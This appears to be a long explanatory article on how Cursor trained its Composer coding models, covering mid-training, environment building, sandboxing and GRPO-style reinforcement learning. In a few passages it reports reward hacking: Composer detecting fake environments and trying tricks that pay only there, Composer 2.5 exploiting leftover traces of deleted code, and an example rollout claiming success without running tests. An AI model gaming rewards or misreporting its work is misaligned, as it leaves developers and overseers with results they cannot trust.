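This measure ranked ten base models almost exactly as SWE-bench Verified ranked their finished versions, with a rank correlation of 0.964 (1 would be perfect agreement). Averaging over every step of the rollouts gave 0.915. HumanEval, a popular test of writing short functions, gave −0.394, so if anything it ranked the models backwards. The comparison was not controlled, since the models came from different companies, and Yu and colleagues could repeat it under identical fine-tuning for only three of them. Still, the result suggests that Cursor was right to look at likelihood, and that the likelihood of a successful agent's actions is a better guide than the likelihood of files in a repository.

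### Does the stage help reinforcement learning?

The broadest evidence that it does comes from *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each model received about 27 billion tokens of mid-training, followed by reinforcement learning. The average score over six benchmarks in maths, programming and science rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning alone improved most of the models far less, and left their scores on AIME, a maths competition, near zero. The choice of data also mattered much more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Adding science to the mid-training mix raised the later gains on a science test by 17 to 28 points, whereas changing the mix of reinforcement learning tasks moved results by less than 2.

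Cursor should not expect an effect of that size, because Kimi K2.5 could already reason at length before answering. The models that Runwal and colleagues trained learned to do this from the many worked solutions in their mid-training data.

Mid-training also uses compute that could go to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues held the total fixed and varied the split. Their models had learned to solve problems of up to 10 arithmetic operations, and both later stages used problems of 11 to 14. On new problems in that range, models did best on their first attempt when 80 per cent of the compute had gone to mid-training. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, which none of the models had practised, they did better when most of the compute had gone to reinforcement learning. Some mid-training still helped on these harder problems, where the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by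 10.8 per cent. These models had only 100 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of Kimi's, and solved artificial puzzles. But if the pattern holds for coding agents, a company that wants its model to handle unusually long and difficult tasks should do some continued pretraining and then put most of its compute into reinforcement learning.

The test by Singhal and colleagues is again the closest to Cursor's case, because it involves coding agents. They fine-tuned a mid-trained model and one without mid-training in the same way, then gave both the same 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The mid-trained model began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and finished at 63.0 per cent against 60.4. Neither model improved over the 20 steps, so the run shows only that the lead lasted through the start of reinforcement learning, not that mid-training lets a model gain more from it.

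They also found that most of the benefit came from transcripts of agents at work, which made up about a tenth of their mix. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the full mix raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent, while the same mix without transcripts reached only 60.5. Cassano mentions libraries, code patterns and web data, but Cursor has not said whether its mix contained any transcripts. If it did not, continued pretraining may have added less than its size suggests. However, these models went through fine-tuning, whereas Composer 2 went through a long run of reinforcement learning, which might make better use of plain knowledge of code.

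Research on maths problems is more mixed. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models that first trained on solutions they had generated solved 48.1 per cent of problems within 64 attempts after reinforcement learning, compared with 44.2 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against mid-training. Any amount of mid-training on examples lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's performance, and the model recovered to slightly above its original score only after reinforcement learning. A strong model may learn little from a new mix of data and may lose some of its existing ability. Kimi K2.5 was also a strong model, so the benefit to Composer 2 depended on how much in Cursor's data was new to Kimi.

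### What the model may have forgotten

Training on a narrow mix can overwrite a model's other abilities, because the same weights serve all of them. The usual protection is a low learning rate combined with replay, which means mixing in some of the original kind of pretraining data. Singhal and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens with 20 per cent replay and a low rate, and its scores in general knowledge, maths, code and common sense stayed within 1.2 points of where they started. When a smaller model was trained with replay at a rate five times higher, its score on the maths test MATH-500 fell from 79.7 to 61.7. They still chose the higher rate for that model's main run because it produced a better agent.

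Such losses may not show up in an average. In one of Runwal and colleagues' models, the average over six general benchmarks rose slightly, from 66.2 to 66.5, even though scores fell by about 5 points on each of three tests of common sense and truthfulness. A gain of 18 points in school maths outweighed those losses.

Fine-tuning may harm a model's general abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on maths lowered models' scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. If the same holds for Composer 2, most of the risk to its general abilities would come from continued pretraining and the fine-tuning at the end of it.

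Cursor has published no general benchmarks for Composer 2, so the extent of any forgetting is unknown. The web data in its training mix may have limited forgetting by acting as replay. Cassano seems to regard some forgetting as desirable, since he speaks of freeing the weights from "distractions". That makes sense for poetry, but it is harder to know what else a coding model can do without, since fixing the discount code, for example, may also require knowing how sales tax works.

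### A different optimizer for Composer 2.5

For the continued pretraining of Composer 2.5, Cursor switched from AdamW to Muon. An optimizer turns gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to lower the loss, into actual updates. AdamW scales the update for each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. A matrix *M* of accumulated gradients can be split into independent directions of different strengths, and Muon makes all the strengths equal:

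$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; U V^{\top}$$

This keeps a few dominant directions from crowding out the weaker ones, which may carry information about rarer patterns in the data. Computing the split exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications, a method called Newton–Schulz. Cursor applies Muon to each attention head and each expert separately. The experts' weights are spread over many chips, and Muon works on whole matrices, so the weights must be transferred between chips, which takes time. Cursor overlapped these transfers with computation, which reduced the optimizer step to 0.2 seconds for the trillion-parameter model. Cursor has not published a comparison with AdamW, so Muon's contribution to Composer 2.5 is unknown.

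## What tasks and environments did the model practise in?

Composer 2 practised on software tasks that resemble its users' requests. It made each attempt in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), with nearly the same tools as in Cursor's product. Cursor built these environments itself and used the previous Composer model to install the software in them.

### The mix of tasks

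According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor chose tasks that reflect the most common uses of its agent. Most requests end in changes to files, but developers also ask the agent to write a plan, fix a version control problem or monitor a long-running job. Popular benchmarks leave out much of this work. SWE-bench, for instance, consists mainly of isolated bug fixes. A model that practised only on bug fixes could learn to make edits in response to every request, even when a developer only wants to know why `checkout.py` subtracts the discount.

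Cursor uses each prompt for one group of attempts and one update, then never trains on it again. The usual reason for such a rule is that a model can memorise the answer to a task it sees repeatedly. Under this rule, a longer run needs more tasks, but not necessarily more codebases, since one codebase can supply many different prompts.

Later in training, Cursor shifted the mix towards harder tasks, a step it calls upsampling. It judged difficulty by simple measures, such as how many turns a rollout took and how many thinking tokens the model wrote while reasoning. Because Cursor did not repeat prompts, it must have drawn more of its new prompts from harder tasks, rather than repeating hard examples as upsampling often does.

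These measures are easy to compute, and nobody has to read the tasks to apply them, but they are crude. An agent may take 80 turns because a bug is subtle, or because a missing package stops the tests from running and the agent spends 60 turns trying to install it. If Cursor did not filter out the second kind of task, upsampling would give the model more of those tasks.

### From a repository to a working environment

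A repository usually contains a program's source code but not everything the program needs to run. The online shop might depend on 40 libraries, a database, a file of passwords and a payment service. Until someone provides these or replacements for them, the agent can read `cart.py` but cannot test a fix.

Several companies sell ready-made environments for reinforcement learning. Cassano said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that Cursor uses none of them, because the code-sharing site GitHub already has a very large supply of repositories. A model can turn a repository into a working environment by installing its dependencies. Cassano said the vendors could be useful for tasks that need other services running. For example, an agent testing a database migration, which changes how a database organises its records, needs an actual database.

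Cursor's autoinstall system uses an older Composer model to prepare environments for a newer one. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Composer 1.5 did this for Composer 2. The process has two stages.

In the first stage, an agent receives the repository at a fixed version. It reads the instructions and build files, tries the usual commands for the programming language, and proposes 10 commands that should work after a successful installation, with a general description of the output each should produce. For the shop, it might propose running the cart tests and expect a list of passes, or starting the web server and expect a message that the server is ready.

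In the second stage, a separate agent is given the original, unconfigured repository and three of the 10 commands. It installs packages and changes settings to make the commands run. When it finishes, Autoinstall runs all three and compares their output with the first agent's descriptions. If any command fails, the second stage starts again. After five failures, Cursor discards the environment.

Splitting the work this way makes it harder for the installing agent to declare success too early. If the agent chose its own test at the end, it could pick a command that already worked. Instead, the targets exist before installation begins, and the check involves running them.

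The installing agent often had to create stand-ins for files, data and services it could not obtain. Composer 1.5 made placeholder images and fake database tables, and it set up local substitutes for online file storage. If a program needed other processes running in the background, the agent could write a script to launch them at the start of each rollout.

Jain and colleagues tested autoinstall on Celo, a large blockchain project with sparse documentation. The first agent searched the project's website for more instructions and included a minimal application among its proposed commands. The second agent found that it also needed Foundry, a separate set of tools, and read Foundry's documentation online. Its first attempt failed because the application would not start. On the second attempt, it created a mock user, and the application ran.

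This example shows that an agent can handle a difficult installation, but Cursor has not published the share of repositories it discarded, so we don't know how often agents succeed. The discarded repositories are unlikely to be a random sample, because a company's old, badly documented codebase is harder to install than a tidy open-source library. Discarding them could leave the model with too little practice on the sort of code that many developers work with.

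An environment can also pass its checks with a poor substitute for a real service. If the shop's fake payment service approves every card, all three commands may work, but the model cannot learn to handle a declined payment from rollouts in that environment. Autoinstall prepares an environment before anyone knows which task will use it, so the installing agent cannot tell which substitutes need to be realistic.

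Building working environments is still worth the effort. In a broken environment, the model spends its tokens repairing the installation, and some tasks become impossible, so Cursor pays for rollouts from which the model learns nothing. Cursor has found the same problem with its cloud agents, which work for customers on remote machines. When these agents did badly, the cause was repeatedly an environment where they could not run or check their work, although a user might have blamed the model.

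Jain and colleagues expect each generation of Composer to be better at setting up repositories than the last. Composer 2 scored 61.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that includes setting up software, against 47.9 per cent for Composer 1.5. A more capable model should be able to set up some of the repositories that its predecessor could not.

### The same tools, with a few exceptions

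Cassano's definition of an environment includes the installed software, the harness, and the check that produces the reward. He thinks the harness is fairly easy to move between environments and the machine underneath it is the hard part.

Every training environment starts with a shared library of Cursor's tools. Some of them, such as semantic search, which finds code by meaning, rely on outside services and cannot run entirely inside the virtual machine. Cursor therefore maintains a second copy of its product's server software, called a shadow deployment, and uses it to prepare the training data and run the rollouts. The model gets the same responses it would get in the product, and bursts of training traffic do not slow the service for customers.

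Robinson, speaking about the first Composer, used semantic search as an example of why this is worth doing. Composer did 23.5 per cent better, in relative terms, on a test of questions about codebases when it had the tool. Nearly every model improved, but Composer improved especially strongly, which Robinson attributed to its practice with the tool. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared models with and without the tool during the test, so it cannot separate the effect of practice from other differences between Composer and the other models.

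Practice can also replace instructions in the prompt. Cassano said that the exact behaviour of some tools is hard to describe briefly, and that the model learns the best way to use them through training. He thinks Composer would behave as intended even without a prompt from Cursor.

One deliberate difference between training and the product is that Cursor checks tool inputs more strictly in training. Suppose the product's file reader quietly corrects a small mistake in a file name. If the training version did the same, a call with the mistake would work as well as a correct one, so training would not discourage the mistake. The stricter version rejects the call, and the model uses up a turn. The model should then make fewer such mistakes in the product, where the lenient version still corrects the rest.

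Cursor also removes tools, which it says makes the model easier to steer. A model that always practised with the full set might come to depend on one tool and try to call it even when it isn't available. Cursor sets the available tools and their behaviour separately for each environment, so they vary somewhat during training.

Some of the mismatch is much harder to remove. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A developer may interrupt, answer a question badly or decide halfway through that the discount should apply before tax. A second model can play the developer, but its errors then become part of the training. For this reason, Cursor also trains Composer on feedback from real sessions. According to Cassano, Composer can also sometimes detect that an environment is fake,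 and then tries tricks that would earn a reward only in that environment.

### Anyrun

Cursor runs the environments on Anyrun, its internal platform for executing untrusted code. Customers' cloud agents also run on Anyrun, so the model practises on the kind of machine it may later use.

Each environment is a small virtual machine run by Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon that adds little overhead. Developers more often isolate programs in containers, which are lighter but share the core of the operating system with other containers on the same computer. Cassano said that ordinary containers don't work very well for copying a developer's machine. A full virtual machine can run the shop's database, its web server and a browser in which the agent clicks through the checkout. It also better isolates the model, which tries out shell commands thousands of times an hour.

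Reinforcement learning needs these machines in bursts. Cassano gave the example of a request for 100,000 at once. An Anyrun cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of environments and start more than 500 per second, so a single cluster at that rate would need

$$\frac{100{,}000}{500 \text{ per second}} = 200 \text{ seconds}$$

Cursor spreads the work over several clusters, which shortens the wait for machines and protects the training run if one cluster fails. At 10 machines per second, the same burst would take nearly three hours, leaving the expensive chips that generate the model's actions mostly idle.

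Fitting so many environments onto physical computers is hard because their needs change. An environment may use a lot of processing power while it starts and very little while it waits for the model's next action. If Anyrun reserved each environment's peak usage, most of the hardware would sit idle, but if it reserved the average, a batch of environments starting together could overload a computer. Anyrun therefore measures how busy each computer's processor, memory and disk are and takes this into account when it places new environments.

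Anyrun can also snapshot an environment's memory and disk, or fork both into a second copy that runs independently. A copy of the disk alone would preserve the agent's edit to `checkout.py`, but not the running web server or the test basket. With the memory included, Cursor can save a rollout partway through and resume it after a hardware failure, or keep the final state for grading and later inspection. Although Cursor doesn't list this use, forking could also give every attempt in a group the same starting point, so that differences in reward come from the model's actions rather than the machine.

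An agent needs the internet to install packages and read documentation, but it could also do damage there, for example by sending real emails or placing real orders while testing the shop. Each attempt in a group could repeat the damage. All internet traffic from the environments therefore goes through a service called Anygress, which applies detailed rules to each request and removes sensitive information from the headers.

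Anygress redirects connections at a lower level than the machine's settings. Putting its address in those settings would be simpler, but programs can see them, and some behave differently as a result. Since most web traffic is encrypted, Anyrun also installs a certificate at startup that makes programs in the environment trust Anygress, which can then read their requests and apply its rules. The connection looks direct to an ordinary program, though an agent that searched for the certificate could presumably find it.

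### Running out of hard tasks

The more the model improves, the fewer of its tasks are useful. It learns how to get a task right only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If it solves a task with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

Dzhulgakov gave 16 and 128 attempts per task as examples. With 16, the chance of getting both successes and failures is nearly 100 per cent if the model solves the task half the time, 81 per cent if it succeeds nine times in ten, and only 15 per cent if it succeeds 99 times in 100. All 16 attempts use compute regardless of the result. Composer's reward also covers style and effort, so an easy task can still teach the model to work faster or more tidily, but not to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

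Cursor reports running into this limit: Composer improves during reinforcement learning until it gets most of the training problems right. Upsampling hard tasks only postpones this, because it uses them up sooner. For Composer 2.5, Cursor both selected and created harder tasks during the run, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. That is a large change in approach, but without a count for either model, we can't tell how much of the training was synthetic.

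Cursor makes some of these tasks by feature deletion, which requires a codebase with a large set of tests. Suppose the online shop also accepts gift cards, and 12 of its 200 tests check this feature. An agent receives the shop's complete code and removes the gift-card code while keeping everything else working. The new task is to put the feature back, and the reward depends on the tests. The shop's discount codes could not be used this way, since no existing test covers them.

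| State of the shop | 188 other tests | 12 gift-card tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Pass |
| After the deletion | Pass | Fail |
| After a successful rollout | Pass | Pass |

The first row guarantees that a solution exists, because the original code is one. The second confirms that the feature is gone and that the agent has not broken the rest of the shop. No person has to write or grade a solution. The exercise can be made longer and harder by removing more code, from a single function up to a feature that touches 15 files.

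The method also has weaknesses. The gift-card tests call functions by name, so unless the prompt specifies those names, a correct solution that uses different ones will fail. If the codebase is public, the deleted code may have been in the model's pretraining data, and the model may have partly memorised it. Traces of the deleted code can also remain in the environment, and Composer 2.5 learned to exploit some of them.

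Feature deletion also doesn't fit well with Cursor's aim of matching real use. Developers ask for new features, but rarely ones that fill an exact gap in a thoroughly tested codebase. Their requests are often vague, so the agent also has to work out what they want. A model trained mostly on deleted features could become very good at passing tests without getting better at interpreting a complaint such as "total is wrong when I use a discount code". Cursor makes synthetic tasks in a range of ways, which should reduce this risk, but feature deletion is the only method it has described for Composer 2.5.

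The problem became more pressing with the next model, Grok 4.5, a more general model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that many tasks had to be hard enough for even frontier models to fail. Engineers specified each of these tasks and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of the environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The tasks can't be made too hard, because the new model must still solve a task occasionally to learn from it.

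## How does reinforcement learning turn attempts into a better model?

Reinforcement learning improves Composer 2 by comparing several attempts at the same task and making the actions in the better ones more likely. Cursor's version builds on GRPO, a widely used algorithm, but leaves out two steps that distort the comparison.

### From rewards to new weights

The aim is to raise the expected reward *J*, which is the average over all the rollouts the model might produce for a prompt *x*. If τ is a rollout, *R*(τ) its reward and *P*_θ(τ | *x*) its probability, then

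$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)$$

Training needs the gradient of *J*, written ∇_θ *J*, which gives the effect on *J* of a slight increase in each weight. Nobody can add up every possible rollout. But since ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, the gradient is also an average over the rollouts the model actually produces, so a sample is enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)\Big]$$

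The logarithm turns the product of probabilities for a rollout into a sum. The terms for the environment's responses do not depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero. The training software can therefore improve an agent without a model of how a shell or a test suite behaves.

This estimate is very noisy because it reinforces every attempt with a reward above zero, including poor ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows why subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so ∇log *P* averages to zero, and so does any fixed multiple of it.

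A convenient baseline is the mean reward of the group. The difference between a rollout's reward and this mean is its advantage. For a group of *G* rollouts from one prompt, the estimate becomes

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \sum_{i=1}^{T_j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,i} \mid h_{j,i}), \qquad A_j = R_j - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_k$$

Here *R*_j is the reward of rollout *j*, *A*_j is its advantage and *T*_j is its number of actions. The *i*-th action in that rollout is *a*_{j,i}, and *h*_{j,i} is everything that came before it. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this only multiplies each advantage by (*G* − 1)/*G* compared with using the mean of the other rollouts. That factor is the same for every rollout if the group size *G* is fixed.

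The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes this kind of method as a policy gradient with several samples per prompt and a fixed group size, but it doesn't give a formula or the group size.

Suppose four rollouts in the online shop example earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Two delete the subtraction in `checkout.py`, one deletes it in `cart.py`, and the last changes the wrong line and reports success without running a test. The mean reward is 0.75, so the advantages are +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75. If all four began with the same search for "discount", the advantages for that search add up to zero, and the update makes it neither more nor less likely. Only the three successful rollouts included writing a test, so that action becomes more likely.

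Within a single rollout, the method gives every token the model wrote the same advantage, whether or not it helped. In the failed rollout, the model may have read both files sensibly before its mistake, but the update discourages those reads too. Such errors average out only over many groups.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The previous standard algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, which for Kimi K2.5 could mean another trillion parameters. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline instead, which removes the need for a second network but requires more rollouts. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH,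 a set of competition problems.

A simpler alternative is to keep the successful attempts and fine-tune on them. When DeepSeek tried this on a smaller model, fine-tuning on fresh successes from the current model worked clearly better than fine-tuning on successes collected once at the start, and GRPO worked better still. *DeepSeekMath* attributes GRPO's advantage to its ability to penalise bad answers and to reinforce good ones by different amounts. That is plausible, but GRPO also got its rewards from a learned reward model in this comparison, while the fine-tuning runs only checked whether the answer was correct.

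Cursor uses the Adam optimizer for this stage and updates all of the model's weights. Training only a small set of added weights would require fewer computing resources.

### Two steps Cursor removed from GRPO

Original GRPO multiplies the gradient of each token in rollout *j* by a different number from Cursor's. With *L*_j for the rollout's length in tokens, and ignoring the limits GRPO places on large updates,

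$$w_j^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{L_j} \cdot \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}, \qquad w_j^{\text{Cursor}} = R_j - \text{mean}(R)$$

Liu and colleagues proposed dropping both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length in tokens, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long failure. Suppose two failed rollouts have the same advantage of −0.75, but one has 2,000 tokens and the other has 20,000. Each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty, so training favors longer failures over shorter ones. Among successes, the shorter rollouts get the stronger push per token.

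Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, the responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. Some of the growth therefore came from GRPO's division by response length, so longer responses don't necessarily show that a model is learning to reason, as is often assumed. When a coding agent searches a codebase for 20,000 tokens and still fails, the user loses time and money.

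Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Cursor's rewards cover style as well as correctness, so four correct rollouts might earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.98 because one has a clumsy comment.

| Rewards | Minus the mean | Then divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | +0.005, +0.005, +0.005, −0.015 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

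The division makes a clumsy comment count as much as leaving the shop's customers with the wrong total, when it would otherwise count for a fiftieth as much. Cursor says it dropped the step because small differences in behaviour get "massively upweighted" in groups where every rollout is equally correct. The problem would also have grown during training, because such groups become more common as the model solves more of its tasks. It would be worst with only two rollouts per prompt, because *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, not its size.

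The division distorts training even when rewards are simply 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what GRPO maximises in that case. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, and with large groups,

$$\text{Dr. GRPO: } p, \qquad \text{GRPO: } 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The last expression is the weight GRPO gives to a small improvement in the success rate. It equals 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 99 per cent, so GRPO gives an extra percentage point five times as much weight on a nearly solved task as on one the model solves half the time. It gives the same extra weight to tasks the model almost never solves. A company might want more weight on those hard tasks, but it can get the same effect more directly by choosing harder tasks, as Cursor did.

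How much the division hurts depends on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when a learned model supplied finely graded, noisy rewards, because the division had amplified the noise in groups with similar scores. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and reliable. Composer 2's reward mixes correctness with graded judgements of style, so it is closer to the case in which removal helps. Cursor has not published its own comparison.

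### Rollouts that reach the length limit

Some rollouts reach the length limit before the agent finishes. They usually score badly, though the agent may have been making good progress. The 2025 training system DAPO masks these rollouts, or leaves them out of the update, on the grounds that the low score reflects the limit rather than the quality of the work.

Cursor tried masking at small scale, saw no benefit and decided against it. Its report also cites mixed results from other groups. In one study, masking made short and medium-length answers clearer and more accurate but did little for the longest reasoning tasks. In another, output length grew too quickly.

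An example explains the second result. Suppose the agent in the shop tries to rewrite the whole payment system and hits the limit. With masking, the rollout is not penalised, so training never discourages this sort of overreach. Without masking, training lowers the probability of everything in the rollout. Masking also matters less for Composer 2 than for most models, because the agent can summarise its work and continue, so fewer rollouts hit the limit. Still, a small-scale test is limited evidence about a run with much longer tasks.

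### Keeping the model close to a reference

Cursor also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, which in most such training is a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Cursor discloses neither β nor which reference it uses.

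The reward covers only part of what developers want, so a model that drifts far may find strange ways to score well or lose abilities that the reward does not test. Liu and colleagues leave out the penalty for drifting, arguing that it is unnecessary when the reward is a fixed rule, such as checking a maths answer, and that dropping it saves the memory a second model would need. Like them, Cursor removed the two divisions, but it kept the penalty. Their argument applies less well to Cursor's reward, which includes judgements of style and communication.

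The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let *q*(*z*) be the probability that the current policy gives to a piece of text *z*, *p*(*z*) the reference's probability, and *r* = *p*/*q*. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[-\log r(z)]$$

This is zero if the two agree and grows as they move apart. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so training software estimates it from the text the model has written. Two common estimators are

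$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$$

Both are correct on average, because *r* averages to 1 under *q* and the extra term in *k*₃ cancels. The extra term is meant to reduce noise. When *r* is close to 1, *k*₃ is close to zero and never negative, whereas *k*₁ jumps above and below zero. But *k*₃ becomes very large when *r* is large. If the model writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference gave 0.5, then *r* is 500, *k*₁ is about −6 and *k*₃ is about 493, so that one token can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

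Two normal distributions with unit variance show how fast this gets worse. Let *q* have mean 0 and *p* have mean *d*. Then

$$\log r = dz - \tfrac{d^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{d^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(k_1) = \mathrm{Var}(dz) = d^2$$

For *k*₃ we also need the variance of *r* and its covariance with log *r*. Under *q*, the average of *r*² is exp(*d*²), so Var(*r*) = exp(*d*²) − 1. The covariance is *d* times the average of *zr* under *q*, which is just the mean of *p*, so it equals *d*². Putting these together,

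$$\mathrm{Var}(k_3) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(\log r) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, \log r) = e^{d^2} - 1 - d^2$$

| Distance *d* | True KL | Variance of *k*₁ | Variance of *k*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 8,093 |

*k*₃ is the better estimator up to a distance of about 1.1, but quickly becomes useless beyond that. Cursor therefore chose *k*₁, citing *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) and its own plot, which uses synthetic distributions like these. The plot demonstrates the risk of using *k*₃, but doesn't show that Composer 2 ever drifted far enough from its reference for that risk to matter.

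Cursor's report doesn't specify where the penalty is applied, which determines whether a *k*₁ penalty works. One option is to subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant. The other, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced with GRPO, is to add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. The second option fails for *k*₁ because the reference is fixed, so the gradient of *k*₁ is ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero. This is also why a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. The penalty then adds noise to the update without pulling the model towards the reference.

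Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths.

| Estimator and place | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| *k*₁ in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| *k*₃ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
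| *k*₃ in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Of the two stable options, *k*₁ in the reward produced better models. With a weak penalty, one of the models scored, in relative terms, 6 per cent higher on maths and 19 per cent higher on science questions outside the training data. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that *k*₁ in the loss had the same weakness in a different type of language model, where the policy drifted unchecked and the gradients grew out of control.

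Both of Cursor's arguments are about the estimator's value, which is what matters in the reward, so Cursor probably put the penalty there. In the loss, the value of *k*₁ doesn't affect the weight updates, so its low variance would be no advantage. Cursor also rejects a third estimator, *k*₂ = (log *r*)²/2, because its value is biased, which is a good reason to avoid it in the reward. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that its gradient in the loss is correct on average as long as the rollouts come from the current weights, so bias is a poor reason to avoid it there.

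Cursor trains on rollouts that are often slightly out of date, and the penalty may also have helped keep that training stable. In a similar test by Shah and colleagues, which used Dr. GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, training on stale rollouts was unstable without a penalty and stable with *k*₁ in the reward. None of the four combinations gives a correct gradient with stale rollouts, so this result is empirical and has no theoretical support. It also comes from a model far smaller than Composer 2.

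### New solutions, or old ones more often?

A common objection to this kind of training is that it teaches a model nothing new. The update can only reinforce attempts the model has already made, so perhaps it just makes the model produce its best existing solutions more reliably. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint of this when it reported that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer over many attempts more likely to be right, but didn't raise the chance that at least one attempt was right.

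That chance is called pass@*k*. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured it for many models before and after reinforcement learning, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

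Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, since wrong reasoning can still produce the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found that, for most of those the original model had solved, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Guessing is hardly an issue in programming because a solution must pass a set of tests.

Cursor reports a different pattern for Composer 2. On a held-out set of tasks that included CursorBench, both the average score and the best-of-*K* score, the best result among *K* attempts, rose steadily during reinforcement learning. Alexander Rush of Cursor said in a talk that *K* was 16. In its technical report, Cursor concludes that reinforcement learning is "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths", and Rush suggests in his summary that the model is "learning new solution paths rather than just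 concentrating on known ones".

The scores rule out one version of the objection, in which the average rises while best-of-16 stays flat or falls. But they don't show that the model found new solutions. If training raises the success rate on a task from 1 to 20 per cent, best-of-16 rises from 15 to 97 per cent, even though the model could sometimes solve the task before training.

Best-of-16 can rise even while the range of tasks the model can solve shrinks. For example, before training, a model might solve one task 10 per cent of the time and another 0.5 per cent of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90 per cent of the time and never solve the second.

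| Average over both tasks | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 45% | 86% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

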